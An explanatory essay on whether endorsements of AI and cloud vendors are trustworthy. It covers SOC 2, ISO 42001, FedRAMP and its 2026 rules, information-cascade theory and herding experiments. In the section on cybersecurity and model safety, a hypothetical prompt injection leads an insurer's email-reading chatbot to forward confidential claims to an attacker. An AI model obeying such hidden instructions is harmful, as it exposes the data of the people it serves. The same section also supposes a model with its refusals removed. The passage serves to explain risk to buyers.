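# How one endorsement spreads trust in an AI vendor, and whether the trust is earned

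## What endorsements of cloud and AI vendors examine

A company that buys an AI service from a vendor can rarely inspect it. For example, an insurer might want a chatbot to summarise claims for its staff. The model runs on the vendor's computers, or on machines the vendor rents from a cloud provider (a firm that supplies computing power and software over the internet). The insurer cannot read the vendor's code or watch its engineers test the model. It can see some signals from outside, such as an accounting firm's SOC 2 report on the vendor's security controls, certificates for the international standards ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, a listing with FedRAMP (the US federal programme that reviews the security of cloud services), news of the vendor's contract with a government agency, and perhaps a research institute's published test of the model.

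All of these are endorsements, which here means public acts by a respected body that others read as approval of a vendor. Buyers often rely on them instead of checking for themselves, which is why vendors advertise them. Whether buyers are right to do so depends on the scope of each endorsement, meaning the properties, systems and dates that the endorser examined. Scopes differ much more than the badges on a vendor's website suggest.

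The insurer could not settle the matter by trying the product for a month. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) explains why with two terms from management research. Outsiders can detect a "credence attribute", such as bias in an AI system, only through repeated observation or at great cost. They cannot detect a "Potemkin attribute" without inside information, and the paper puts a system's security and the extent of the developer's testing in that group. Certification is supposed to give buyers this inside information.

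Certification can fail because a vendor holds a certificate without meeting its criteria, or because meeting the criteria does not produce the result the programme wanted. To guard against false certificates, Cihon and colleagues recommend that assessors be qualified and independent of the applicant, reassess the applicant continually, and gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. Few of the endorsements in the insurer's file meet all of those conditions.

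### Reports, certificates, contracts and tests

Business customers often ask software vendors for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the vendor's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria always include security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The vendor hires and pays the firm, decides which systems the report covers, and writes the list of controls. The report contains the firm's opinion and a list of exceptions, so a buyer who sees only the SOC 2 logo does not learn what the firm found wrong.

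ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security. An accredited certification body checks that the company identifies its risks, picks controls to deal with them and reviews its own performance. The certificate lasts three years, with a lighter audit each year. The company again pays and proposes the scope, which may be one product or one office. ISO 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same method to AI. The auditor looks for AI policies, risk assessments, studies of the effect on people, and somebody responsible for each. Cihon and colleagues surveyed AI certification in 2021 and found no schemes aimed at a company's management processes. ISO 42001 fills that gap, but an auditor can grant the certificate without prompting the model.

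An agency contract differs from other endorsements in that the endorser pays the vendor. Purchasing staff ask whether the product meets the agency's need, what it costs, and whether the vendor can deliver. The agency must also accept the security risk before it uses the system, but it seldom publishes its reasoning, so an outsider who treats the contract as proof of safety is guessing at why the agency accepted the risk.

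For a published model test, a government institute, nonprofit or commercial evaluator does examine the model. The evaluator gives it dangerous requests, tries to defeat its safeguards and reports how often the model complied. Evaluators depend on the developer for access, though in 2026 some developers began to embed outside evaluators among their own staff. The findings hold for the version tested and the attacks the evaluators thought of, and developers replace their models every few months.

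| Endorsement | What the examiner looks at | Who examines | Who pays | How long it lasts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Security of one cloud service, through documents, tests and, on the newer route, automated checks | A third-party assessor, then a federal agency or the FedRAMP office | The vendor pays the assessor; the government pays its own reviewers | As long as the vendor keeps up its reporting | How an AI model behaves; how each customer sets up the service |
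| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the vendor's listed controls worked | An accounting firm | The vendor | Covers a past period of months; customers expect a fresh report each year | Systems outside the vendor's chosen boundary; model behaviour |
| ISO 27001 | How the company manages information security | An accredited certification body | The vendor | Three years, with yearly audits | Parts of the company outside the certificate; much of the technical detail |
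| ISO 42001 | How the company manages AI risks | An accredited certification body | The vendor | Three years, with yearly audits | What the model does when someone uses it |
| Agency contract | Price, fit with the agency's need, ability to deliver | The agency's purchasing staff | The agency pays the vendor | The term of the contract | Any public finding on security or model behaviour, in most cases |
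| Published model test | The model's answers and actions under test | A government institute, nonprofit or commercial evaluator | Government, donors or the developer | Until the developer changes the model | Security of the service around the model; misuse that nobody tried |

### The FedRAMP route

FedRAMP deserves the closest look of these endorsements because Congress has written the reuse of its reviews into law. Reuse means relying on another body's review instead of doing one's own. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage, set up the programme in 2011. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing and property agency, runs it. GSA describes the aim as "do once, use many times", according to *Cloud Security* (2024) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes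 for Congress. GAO describes the traditional route as follows.

1. The provider adopts a security baseline, which is a list of required controls. Baselines come in three main levels: low, moderate and high. The level depends on whether a breach would do limited, serious, or severe and even catastrophic harm to an agency. The provider puts the controls in place and describes them in a security plan.
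2. The provider hires a third-party assessor, an accredited private firm. The assessor draws up a test plan with the agency's input, runs the tests and writes a report. The provider then makes a schedule for dealing with the weaknesses.
3. A federal agency that wants the service acts as sponsor. Its staff review the whole package, send back questions and weigh the risk that remains. If they accept it, the agency issues an authority to operate, its own formal permission to use the service.
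4. The FedRAMP office reviews the assessor's plan and report, has the provider fix any remaining problems, and designates the service as authorized.
5. The service appears as authorized in the FedRAMP Marketplace, a public online catalogue.
6. Other agencies find it there, take over the existing package and issue their own authority to operate on the strength of it.

The last step is appealing because the early ones are expensive. Eight providers gave GAO estimates of what they had spent pursuing an authorization, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. Agencies put the cost of sponsoring a service at anything from about $12,000 to $706,000. The figures within each range aren't directly comparable because respondents counted different things. One provider's figure of about $367,000 covered only the assessor, while another's $3 million included staff, contractors and infrastructure changes.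 In April 2023 there were 300 authorized services, and the 24 largest agencies together held 1,478 authorizations to use them, just under five for each service. Outsiders can no longer track that figure on the Marketplace, because FedRAMP (2026) stopped showing reuse counts publicly on 17 July 2026.

The assessor behind a FedRAMP listing tests the service but works for the provider, and the sponsoring agency wants to use the product. FedRAMP does only modest checking of its own on the traditional route, and describes this type of certification as a point-in-time assessment "based primarily on a review of filed paperwork". Reviewers can also approve a weak package, as they did with Microsoft's GCC High service according to Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*. Even so, the provider has to open its systems to a tester and answer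 an agency's questions, which reveals more than a contract announcement does.

A provider keeps its listing as long as it maintains its monitoring and reporting. In July 2026 the programme tested whether providers were still paying attention by writing to the security contact for every certified service. FedRAMP (2026) reported that 652 services responded and 10 did not, even after repeated emails and requests to their agency customers for help. It gave those ten until 4 August to produce a plan or lose their certification. The 99% response rate is reassuring, but it shows only that the contacts read their email. FedRAMP had introduced the rule behind the test because messages about a government emergency directive on Cisco devices had not reached providers that neglected their inboxes.

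### The presumption of adequacy

Under the *FedRAMP Authorization Act* (2022), the security assessment in an authorized service's package "shall be presumed adequate for use in an agency authorization to operate". The Act became law on 23 December 2022 as part of a defence bill, and this rule on reuse is now in the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* (2023).

An agency must presume that the assessment is good enough to base a decision on, but it still has to make that decision, and it need not presume that the service is safe for its purpose. The statute leaves each agency responsible for its own information security and lets the agency head find a "demonstrable need" for more protection than the package describes.

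OMB set out the details of the presumption in July 2024 in memorandum M-24-15. Under *M-24-15 Section IV. The FedRAMP Authorization Process*, the presumption holds only at or below the impact level of the original authorization, and only while the provider meets its continuing obligations. An agency can overcome it if the agency has a demonstrable need or finds the package "wholly or substantially deficient". An agency that does the extra authorization work must record why the earlier package fell short and inform the FedRAMP office.

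The operating rules that came into force in July 2026 give agencies further reason to rely on existing reviews. FedRAMP (2026) bars agencies from requiring more material from a certified provider than FedRAMP does, unless the agency head or a delegate determines that there is a demonstrable need and notifies the programme. Agencies may still ask for clarification. They must review the provider's guide to secure settings, but only "should" read its regular reports. Accepting the package therefore takes less justification than asking for more. There is a fair case for this, because before the presumption a provider could face the same questions from one agency after another, at the taxpayer's expense. The drawback is that a mistake in the first review can affect every agency that reuses it.

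OMB's memorandum states that an authorization "is not an endorsement of a product or service". That is the government's intent, but others do read an authorization as approval. FedRAMP gives them some encouragement by describing the presumption as a way to "engender trust" in the Marketplace. In *What's Changing in 2026*, FedRAMP complains that far too many people, inside and outside government, took an authorization to mean that the whole federal government had accepted the risk.

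The insurer from the opening example is in a weaker position than any agency because it cannot see most of the evidence, though no law requires it to presume that a review is adequate. Providers at the upper levels give agencies monitoring information that, according to FedRAMP, they would typically never share with private-sector customers. A private buyer knows only that the review file exists and, unlike an agency reusing the review, cannot read the file and decide whether to disagree with it.

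Congress gave the Act a five-year life. Unless it legislates again, the presumption drops out of the statute on 23 December 2027.

### FedRAMP 20x

The government has meanwhile been rebuilding the programme as FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced on 21 March 2025. The older route, known as Rev5 after the fifth revision of the federal catalogue of security controls, relies heavily on written descriptions of what a provider does. Under 20x, the provider reports against "Key Security Indicators", which summarise its security capabilities, and supports them as far as possible with automated checks. For instance, instead of writing that all staff use a secure login, a provider might run a script that tests every account each day and sends the results to its customers and FedRAMP.

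FedRAMP began with pilots. The first round, which closed in September 2025, drew 26 submissions and produced an initial 12 approvals at the low level. The second, at the moderate level, ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026 and received 14 qualifying submissions, with the first approvals on 6 March. FedRAMP (2026) judged that automated checks fitted into providers' existing tools, but also reported that assessors were unclear about how deeply and widely to test. This matters because someone independent still has to establish that a script measures the right thing, even if it gives fresh evidence every day.

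On 4 May 2026, FedRAMP replaced the term "authorization" with "certification", to separate its own finding from an agency's authority to operate. It also replaced the low, moderate and high levels with Classes A to D. Class B roughly corresponds to low, Class C to moderate and Class D to high, while the new Class A suits pilots, public information and other uses with negligible risk. The match is only rough because the classes indicate how much information a provider has committed to supply, "not the level of security or protection provided", according to FedRAMP. It adds that some services with excellent security stop at Class A or B to keep their government prices in line with their commercial ones.

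The full rules followed on 24 June 2026. Applications for Class A opened on 3 August and for Classes B and C on 31 August. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the rules bind everyone from 1 January 2027, and the programme will take no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027. Existing Rev5 certifications stay active until at least the end of 2028, so buyers will see both types of certificate for some years. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) that certified providers must file quarterly reports. Quarterly reporting comes closer to the continual assessment that Cihon and colleagues recommend.

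The new rules also remove the sponsor from much of the process. According to FedRAMP, a provider seeking a 20x certificate can apply to it directly, without an agency that has already decided to use the service. This removes an obstacle, since providers had told GAO that sponsors were hard to find. But it also means FedRAMP may list a service before any agency has accepted the risk of using it. On the traditional route, at least one agency had accepted that risk for its own data before the listing. FedRAMP itself accepts no risk on any agency's behalf.

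At the entry level, one endorsement can now lead directly to another. FedRAMP (2026) lets a provider apply for Class A with a SOC 2 Type II report, so an accounting firm's review, paid for by the vendor, can become the basis for a federal listing. However, FedRAMP gives outside frameworks no credit towards the other classes, and agencies should not use a Class A service for more than twelve months unless its provider is seeking a higher class. Private buyers may not notice which class a service is certified in.

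AI companies have been among the early applicants. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November that the AI search company Perplexity had earned the first Class C certificate under the complete new rules, while OpenAI's ChatGPT held a pilot version and Anthropic had a product in the queue. Perplexity's certification covers its Enterprise product and its API platform, which lets other software call its models, so a buyer learns nothing from it about the company's other products.

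### Cybersecurity and model safety

A buyer can't learn from a security endorsement how the model behaves. Cybersecurity is the protection of a system and its data against intrusion, loss and misuse. Model safety is whether an AI model itself behaves acceptably, including when someone tries to misuse it. A service can be secure even if its model is unsafe. Suppose a company takes a model that anyone can download, removes the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and offers it through a well-run cloud service. The company encrypts customers' data, controls staff access tightly, fixes software flaws quickly and keeps complete logs. An assessor could test every control and find nothing wrong, yet the model would still give a clear answer to a customer who asked how to make a nerve agent.

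The vendor meets the criteria, and the criteria protect data as their designers intended, so neither of the failures that Cihon and colleagues describe has happened here. The buyer makes the error by taking "secure" to mean "safe".

The line blurs in places. Suppose the insurer's chatbot can read and send email. An attacker sends it a message containing hidden instructions, and the chatbot follows them and forwards confidential claims to the attacker. The attack exploits how the model treats text, without breaking a password or getting past a firewall, yet the result is a data breach, which security reviews exist to prevent. A reviewer who checks only the hosting would miss this weakness, and so would an evaluator who checks only whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

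FedRAMP could in principle examine some of this, since M-24-15 allows expert teams to attack a service as part of an assessment. But its August 2025 criteria for joining the priority list for chatbots had no requirement about what the chatbot would say. A vendor had to offer features such as single sign-on, keep customers' data separate, show demand from agencies, be on a GSA purchasing schedule and be ready for a quick 20x review (FedRAMP, 2025).

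## Theories of why one approval leads to others

A buyer who can't inspect a vendor can still see who else has bought from it. In 1992 two economics papers showed that rational buyers could copy one another on that evidence until their own information no longer affected their choices. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named this pattern an information cascade. People in the model copy earlier choices because those choices are evidence, not because they are lazy or want to fit in.

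Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, reached a similar result and illustrated it with two restaurants. A hundred diners arrive one at a time. They all start out thinking restaurant A is slightly more likely to be the better one, at 51% to 49%, and each has also had a private tip of equal quality. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the diner whose tip favours A happens to arrive first and chooses A. The second diner's tip for B cancels out the first diner's choice, so she falls back on the 51% and also chooses A. This is the best choice for her, but she would have made it with either tip, so the third diner learns nothing from it and is in the same position as she was. The same is true of each later diner, and all hundred eat at A.

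### The cascade in numbers

Suppose half of all vendors are sound, and each buyer runs a check that gives the right answer two-thirds of the time. Buyers decide one after another, and each sees what earlier buyers decided but not what their checks found. The odds that a vendor is sound start at 1 to 1. A sound vendor is twice as likely as an unsound one to pass a check, and half as likely to fail, so a good result doubles the odds and a bad result halves them.

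1. The first buyer has only their own check and buys if it is good. Everyone else can work out what the check found.
2. If the first buyer bought, a second buyer with a good result has odds of 4 to 1 and buys too. With a bad result the odds are back at 1 to 1. Assume, as Banerjee does, that a buyer who is exactly torn follows their own check, so this one declines. A second purchase therefore reveals a second good result.
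3. The third buyer sees two purchases, which put the odds at 4 to 1, a chance of 0.8 that the vendor is sound. If the third buyer's own check is bad, the odds fall to 2 to 1. That still favours the vendor, so the third buyer buys anyway.
4. The fourth buyer learns nothing from the third purchase, which would have happened whatever the third check found. The fourth buyer is therefore in the same position and also buys. After a hundred approvals the chance that the vendor is sound is still 0.8.

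Together, the hundred buyers hold far more information than that. If the vendor is unsound, about 67 of their checks come out bad and 33 good. If they had published the results, the odds against the vendor would be about 17 billion to 1.

A cascade starts once the buyers who chose one way outnumber those who chose the other by two, which takes fewer than four buyers on average. Everybody ends up buying from one unsound vendor in five, and one sound vendor in five is shut out because its first few checks went badly. Copying does help late buyers, who choose correctly 80% of the time and would manage only 67% alone, but it gives them only a small part of what they could have learned from one another.

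The result doesn't depend much on how buyers break ties. In Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's model, buyers whose evidence is evenly balanced toss a coin, so the second purchase may be due to chance. The probability that the product is good after two approvals is then 0.71, and a third buyer whose own check gives a bad result still buys. More accurate checks don't remove the problem. Gill and Sgroi (2005), in *Sequential Decisions with Tests*, put the chance of a wrong cascade within ten decisions at 20% when checks are right three times in four.

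One of the model's more important assumptions is that buyers make a yes-or-no decision. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of three decades of research, explains that cascades arise partly because such a decision hides how confident the buyer was. If buyers could spend any amount and others could see it, each decision would reveal more and learning could continue. A buyer who starts with a small pilot reveals more about their confidence than one who just signs up, provided that others hear about the pilot.

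Buyers in real markets can also see less than the model assumes, because vendors list their customers but not the companies that considered the product and rejected it. The survey describes a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people see only how many others have adopted something and don't know how many people decided before them. In their model, everybody in a large population ends up adopting it, whether it is good or bad, so a long customer list would be no evidence of quality.

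### One prominent endorser

If a respected body decides first, and its check is right 80% of the time, its approval alone moves the odds to 4 to 1 in the vendor's favor, as much as two approvals based on ordinary checks would. The next buyer still has odds of 2 to 1 after a bad result from an ordinary check, and so buys, as does everyone after.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch show that if the best-informed person, such as an endorser, chooses first, everyone later follows, however slim that person's advantage. This can leave buyers worse off. In a worked example, late buyers choose correctly 80% of the time without an endorser. With an endorser who is right 80% of the time, they do no better, though the first few buyers benefit. With an endorser who is right 70% of the time, all the buyers still follow, so they are right only 70% of the time. Some courts have guarded against the same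 effect by having senior judges vote last, including the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, and US Navy courts, according to the Bikhchandani survey.

All of this assumes that the endorser checked what the buyer cares about. Suppose it examined the hosting's security, but the buyer wants to know whether the model is safe. If safe and unsafe models are equally common behind secure hosting, the approval leaves the odds that the model is safe at 1 to 1. If the buyer's own test of the model then goes badly, the buyer should put the chance that it is safe at one in three. A buyer who misreads the approval as covering the model puts the chance at two in three after the same test, and buys.

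An approval also adds no information if the endorser copied someone else's. If a second body approves a vendor because the first one did, the chance that they are right stays at 0.8. A buyer who mistakes the two approvals for separate checks, each right 0.8 of the time, gets odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. With three such approvals, the buyer would get 0.98. The survey calls this mistake correlation neglect. In models where people make it, their confidence keeps rising as copied approvals accumulate, and they can become certain of the wrong answer. Buyers who understand that they are in a cascade stay at 0.8.

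### The likelihood ratio of an endorsement

The odds sums above are a case of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence. The chance that an endorsed vendor is sound is P(endorsed | sound) × P(sound) ÷ P(endorsed), where the bar means "given that the vendor is". The chance that it is unsound has the same form. Dividing one by the other removes P(endorsed) and leaves:

P(sound | endorsed) ÷ P(unsound | endorsed) = [P(endorsed | sound) ÷ P(endorsed | unsound)] × [P(sound) ÷ P(unsound)]

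The term in the first square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often safe vendors obtain an endorsement as unsafe ones. A buyer who learns of the endorsement should multiply the odds that the vendor is safe by this ratio.

Suppose half of vendors are sound, and 90% of sound vendors can get a certain certificate but only 30% of unsound ones can. Sound vendors are three times as likely to get it, so a certified vendor has a 75% chance of being sound. If 95% of both groups get a report, a vendor that has one still has only a 50% chance of being sound. The same would be true if only 20% of each group got it, so a low pass rate doesn't by itself make the report more useful. Buyers need to know whether unsound vendors fail more often than sound ones, as well as how many vendors fail.

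The result also depends on how common sound vendors are. If only one vendor in ten is sound, the certificate with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the chance that a vendor is sound to just 25%.

Vendors also choose whether to apply, which can push the ratio below 1. Suppose that 30% of sound vendors apply and 90% of those pass, while 60% of unsound vendors apply and 60% of those pass. Then 27% of sound vendors hold the certificate and 36% of unsound ones do. The ratio is 0.75, so a buyer should trust a vendor slightly less after learning that it is certified. Economists call this adverse selection, in which the vendors with the most to hide are the most eager to get certified.

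An approval given inside a cascade has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, because the buyer would have approved the vendor whether or not it was sound.

### Blame, rules and shared savings

Buyers might copy one another for reasons that have little to do with learning. In the cascade model they bear all the consequences of a bad choice, whereas purchasing managers choose for an employer who can't easily judge their skill. Banerjee contrasts the cascade with a 1990 model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein in which this leads managers to copy one another. Some of these managers have useful information and others have none, and they don't know which group they are in. They want their employer to think well of them, so agreeing with an earlier manager is safer than standing out.

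For example, a manager might think that a widely used vendor has a 30% chance of a serious breach and a little-known rival has a 15% chance. If the popular vendor has a breach, the employer treats it as bad luck and docks a tenth of the manager's bonus. If the rival has one, the manager loses the whole bonus. The expected loss is 3% of the bonus with the popular vendor and 15% with the rival, so the manager knowingly picks the vendor that is twice as likely to have a breach. If this drives copying, owners who spend their own money should copy less, and managers should copy more when a board or an insurer compares them with their peers.

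A rule can produce the same run of approvals even if no one learns from earlier approvals or fears for their job. Under the federal presumption of adequacy, an agency has to justify asking for more than the existing review, but doesn't have to justify accepting it. If the rule causes the copying, copying should jump when the rule takes effect, and only among the agencies it covers. The rule doesn't cover private companies, so any rise in their purchases after a federal approval must have another cause, such as companies treating the approval as evidence.

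Shared review also saves money. The survey shows this by adding a small cost to each buyer's check. Once the first buyer has bought, a second buyer gains nothing from checking, since a bad result would only bring the odds back to even. So the second buyer copies the first without checking, and so does every later buyer. A hundred buyers then rely on one check that is right 67% of the time, which is as accurate as each would have been alone, and they save the price of ninety-nine checks.

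They could have done better by spending some of the savings on nine independent checks, which cost less than a tenth as much as a hundred. A majority of nine is right about 86% of the time, provided that none of the checkers sees the others' results first. Banerjee similarly argues that early buyers help everybody if they have to decide without seeing what others chose.

Copying to save money can also lower accuracy if approvals are misreported. Suppose one announcement in ten is wrong about whether the first buyer approved. A buyer who relies on the announcement is right 63% of the time, less often than one who checks, but the gain in accuracy may be worth less than the check costs. If buyers copy to save money, we would expect small buyers to reuse reviews most, because a review costs them the most relative to the contract. We would also expect them to want to read the review itself and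 spend their own effort on what it left out.

### Why vendors pay to be certified

George Akerlof's theory of the "market for lemons", after the slang for a bad used car, explains what an honest vendor can lose when buyers can't tell good from bad. Suppose a careful vendor's service is worth $100 a month to a buyer and costs $80 to provide, while a careless vendor's is worth $40 and costs $30. If half of vendors are careful and buyers can't tell which, buyers will pay $70, the average value. The careful vendors lose money at that price and leave. Buyers realise that only careless vendors remain, and the price falls to $40.

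Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) apply a milder version of this argument to AI in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*. They argue that buyers discount all vendors' claims equally, so a company that pays for safety teams and for outsiders to test its models by attacking them can't charge more for doing so. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small and covers investors, not customers. It supports the claim that outsiders find AI companies hard to judge, but doesn't show that careful vendors are losing sales.

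A certificate can keep the market from failing if its likelihood ratio is high enough. With a ratio of 3, buyers think a certified vendor has a 75% chance of being careful and will pay $85, which covers the careful vendor's costs. With a ratio of 1, the price stays at $70.

Michael Spence's theory of costly signalling, which he developed for education and hiring, explains where a high ratio might come from. Suppose a certificate brings in $1 million of extra profit. A careful vendor already has most of the controls and can get certified for $400,000, while a careless vendor would have to spend $1.5 million. Only the careful vendor applies, so buyers can trust the certificate even if they know nothing about security. But if the assessor accepts well-written documents in place of working controls, the careless vendor might get through for $500,000. Both vendors then apply, and buyers learn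 nothing from the certificate. The signal works only if certification costs careless vendors enough more to deter them, so a high price isn't enough if everyone pays it.

Choosing a strict assessor can fail as a signal for the same reason. In Gill and Sgroi's model, a bad vendor can pick the same test as a good one at no cost, so buyers learn only from the result. Passing a tough test impresses buyers more and failing it does less damage, so vendors in the 2005 model prefer tough tests. *The Optimal Choice of Pre-launch Reviewer* (Gill and Sgroi, 2008) finds that vendors who can change their price after the result choose either the toughest test available or the softest. A soft test tends to suit a vendor whose buyers already have good information, as with a well-known product.

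The certifier's own interests also matter. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a single profit-seeking certifier that sets its own fee and decides what to disclose. The certifier does best by revealing only whether quality clears a minimal standard, and it still captures a large share of the gains from trade. For example, suppose vendors' services are worth anything from $0 to $100, spread evenly, and the certifier passes everyone who pays. Buyers assume an uncertified vendor's service is worthless, so every vendor needs a certificate. Certified services then sell for the average value of $50, and the certifier can charge nearly that much. Buyers learn nothing about which vendors are better, because all of them are certified.

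Lizzeri also shows that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. That seems unlikely to happen unless buyers notice which certifier a vendor used. If buyers see the same SOC 2 logo whichever accounting firm signed the report, the firms have little reason to be strict.

*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) notes that pass-or-fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which tests products for safety, typically keep the exact results confidential. It argues that this can leave the public better informed overall, because middling firms that would avoid an exact public score will accept a simple pass. In the model in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001), a certifier also gives the seller more reason to offer good quality, though still less than if buyers could see quality for themselves.

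*Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result than Lizzeri by letting the certifier sell its findings in pieces. In the paper's example, an engineer sells reports to a landowner whose plot has a three-in-four chance of being stable enough to build on. The plot is worth 1 if stable and 0 if not. The owner can hide any report, and builders can't see which ones the owner bought. To be certain of selling one complete report, the engineer must charge less than 3/16. But the land is stable if it either has no sinkholes or is well compacted, so the engineer can sell a separate report on each for just under 1/8, or nearly 1/4 in total. The owner always finds the next report worth buying, because a good one raises the price of the land and a bad one can be hidden. The owner therefore buys both, and builders learn whether the land is stable, since an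 owner with no good report to show must have unstable land.

Lizzeri's seller already knows the quality of the product, while the landowner in the other model doesn't. An AI vendor usually knows more about its own security than its auditor does, so it is closer to Lizzeri's seller. Both models assume that the certifier reports its findings honestly.

### Predictions that data could test

Cascades should break easily. In the worked example, a hundred approvals rest on two good checks, so one public bad result, from a test no more reliable than an ordinary buyer's, cuts the odds from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. The next buyer whose own check is bad then sees even odds and declines, so private checks affect decisions again. This would happen whether a hundred or a hundred thousand customers had signed up. If the hundred approvals had been independent, a single bad result would barely lower buyers' confidence.

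Regular public testing should therefore do a lot of good. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated the chance that a thousand buyers, whose own checks are right three times in four, end in the correct cascade. It is 0.81 with no public results, 0.86 with one on average, and 0.98 with ten. They give 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village as a possible real case of a broken cascade. None of the growers planted a new hybrid in 1945, 60% did by 1947, and 3% did in 1949, after the villagers decided that it tasted worse. Since the growers had eaten the maize by then, their own experience may explain the reversal better than the fragility of cascades does.

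The other reasons for copying lead to different reactions:

| Why buyers copy | After a bad public test | Who should copy most |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Buyers return to their own checks, however long the customer list | Buyers with the weakest checks of their own |
| Cascade in which buyers count copies as separate checks | Little changes, and less the longer the list | Buyers who can't see which approvals were independent |
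| Avoiding blame | Few leave until a prominent customer does, then many go together | Managers whose employers compare them with their peers |
| Reuse rule | Approvals continue until the endorser withdraws or buyers document an exception | Only buyers whom the rule covers |
| Shared savings | Buyers ask for a new shared review | Small buyers |

New purchases would be a better test than departures, because a customer that has built systems around a vendor may be unable to leave quickly even if it no longer trusts the vendor. Researchers could also test whether buyers understand what an endorser examined. If they do, a certificate for hosting security should not increase their trust in how the vendor's model behaves, unless secure vendors really do build safer models.

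A string of purchases alone is weak evidence that buyers copied one another, since a good vendor would pass most buyers' own checks and win many customers without copying. To show a cascade, a researcher needs cases in which buyers had private information that counted against the vendor but still bought. Market records rarely contain that information, but in a laboratory the experimenter supplies it.

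## Experiments on copying, trust labels and paid auditors

### Guessing the urn

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the cascade model by asking subjects to guess which of two urns the experimenters had secretly chosen. Subjects took turns privately seeing a ball drawn from the urn and then announcing a guess. Later subjects knew the earlier guesses but not the earlier draws, and a correct guess earned money.

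Here a coloured ball stands in for the buyer's check in the worked example. So after two matching guesses, a third subject should usually repeat them whatever the draw shows. The experimenter knows every draw and can see when a subject ignores one.

Anderson and Holt found that rational cascades formed in most of the periods in which the early guesses gave later subjects good reason to follow them. People will therefore disregard their own evidence when the odds favour following the crowd, even when they have no boss to please or rule to obey.

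"Most" still leaves some people who stuck with their own draw when they shouldn't have. The economist Georg Weizsäcker measured how many in a 2010 meta-analysis, which pooled the decisions from many cascade experiments. He grouped together all the decisions made in the same situation, meaning the same experiment, the same earlier guesses and the same private draw. He then counted how often a guess against the private draw would have been right. Wherever that figure exceeded one half, a player who wanted the money should have followed the others. Players did so only 44% of the time, according to Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*

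That figure makes people look very stubborn, but Ziegelmeyer and colleagues argue that Weizsäcker's method exaggerated their stubbornness. He estimated the payoffs from how the draws happened to turn out. A private draw is right two-thirds of the time on average, but if a situation came up twelve times and the draw was right in only five of them, his method implied that the players should have guessed against it. The players knew the true odds and couldn't have foreseen the bad luck. In four of the experimental setups, the method even implied that the first player, who had nobody to copy, should have guessed against the draw.

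Ziegelmeyer and colleagues redid the calculation with the true odds, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 players in 13 experiments. About 95% of the data was the same as Weizsäcker's. Players followed others 60% of the time when doing so gave them the better chance of being right. When their own draw was the better guide, they followed it 92% of the time. The chance of being right had to reach 61% before players went against their own draw half the time, whereas an unbiased player would switch at 50%.

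To check the method, they also simulated players who knew the true odds and made random mistakes, with fewer mistakes when more was at stake. In the more careful of two simulated groups, players went against their own draw 88% of the time when that was the better choice. Weizsäcker's method gave a figure of 61% for the same group, so it would have found stubbornness in players who had none. The real participants still fell short of full rationality on the corrected measure, so some of the bias is genuine.

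It cost them little, though. When they should have followed others, participants earned 87% of what the best choice would have paid, against 93% when they should have trusted their own draw. The bias may also fade with practice. It nearly vanished in a single experiment where the same three economists collected almost 20,000 decisions and participants met many situations. A company picks an AI vendor far less often, so the 60% figure is probably the better guide to its first few choices.

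Later buyers learn more if some earlier buyers act on their own bad checks instead of following the crowd. In the worked example, the vendor has already won two customers. If a third buyer with a bad check buys only 60% of the time, and one with a good check always buys, a sound vendor makes the third sale 87% of the time and an unsound one 73% of the time. The sale raises the odds that the vendor is sound from 4 to 1 to 4.7 to 1, whereas in a strict cascade it would add nothing. Ten such sales in a row would bring the odds to about 21 to 1, and a single refusal would show that a check had gone badly. The real gain would be smaller, because people follow the crowd more readily as its evidence builds up. Even so, a long customer list may be somewhat stronger evidence than the strict cascade model implies.

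Players in the urn game know how accurate everyone's draws are, including their own. A buyer of AI services doesn't know how accurately the bank or ministry that bought before it judged the vendor, and may not know how good its own security review is either.

### One music market, run eight times

A real market happens only once, so nobody can check whether the leading vendor would still lead if its first ten customers had been different. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by building a market they could run several times at once.

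They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and showed them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose songs to play, rated each from one star to five, and could then download it. The website randomly assigned each participant to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other, they also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The website split this second group into eight "worlds" with separate download counts, all starting from zero.

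The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, where people couldn't see one another's choices. They then compared that share with how well the song did in the eight worlds.

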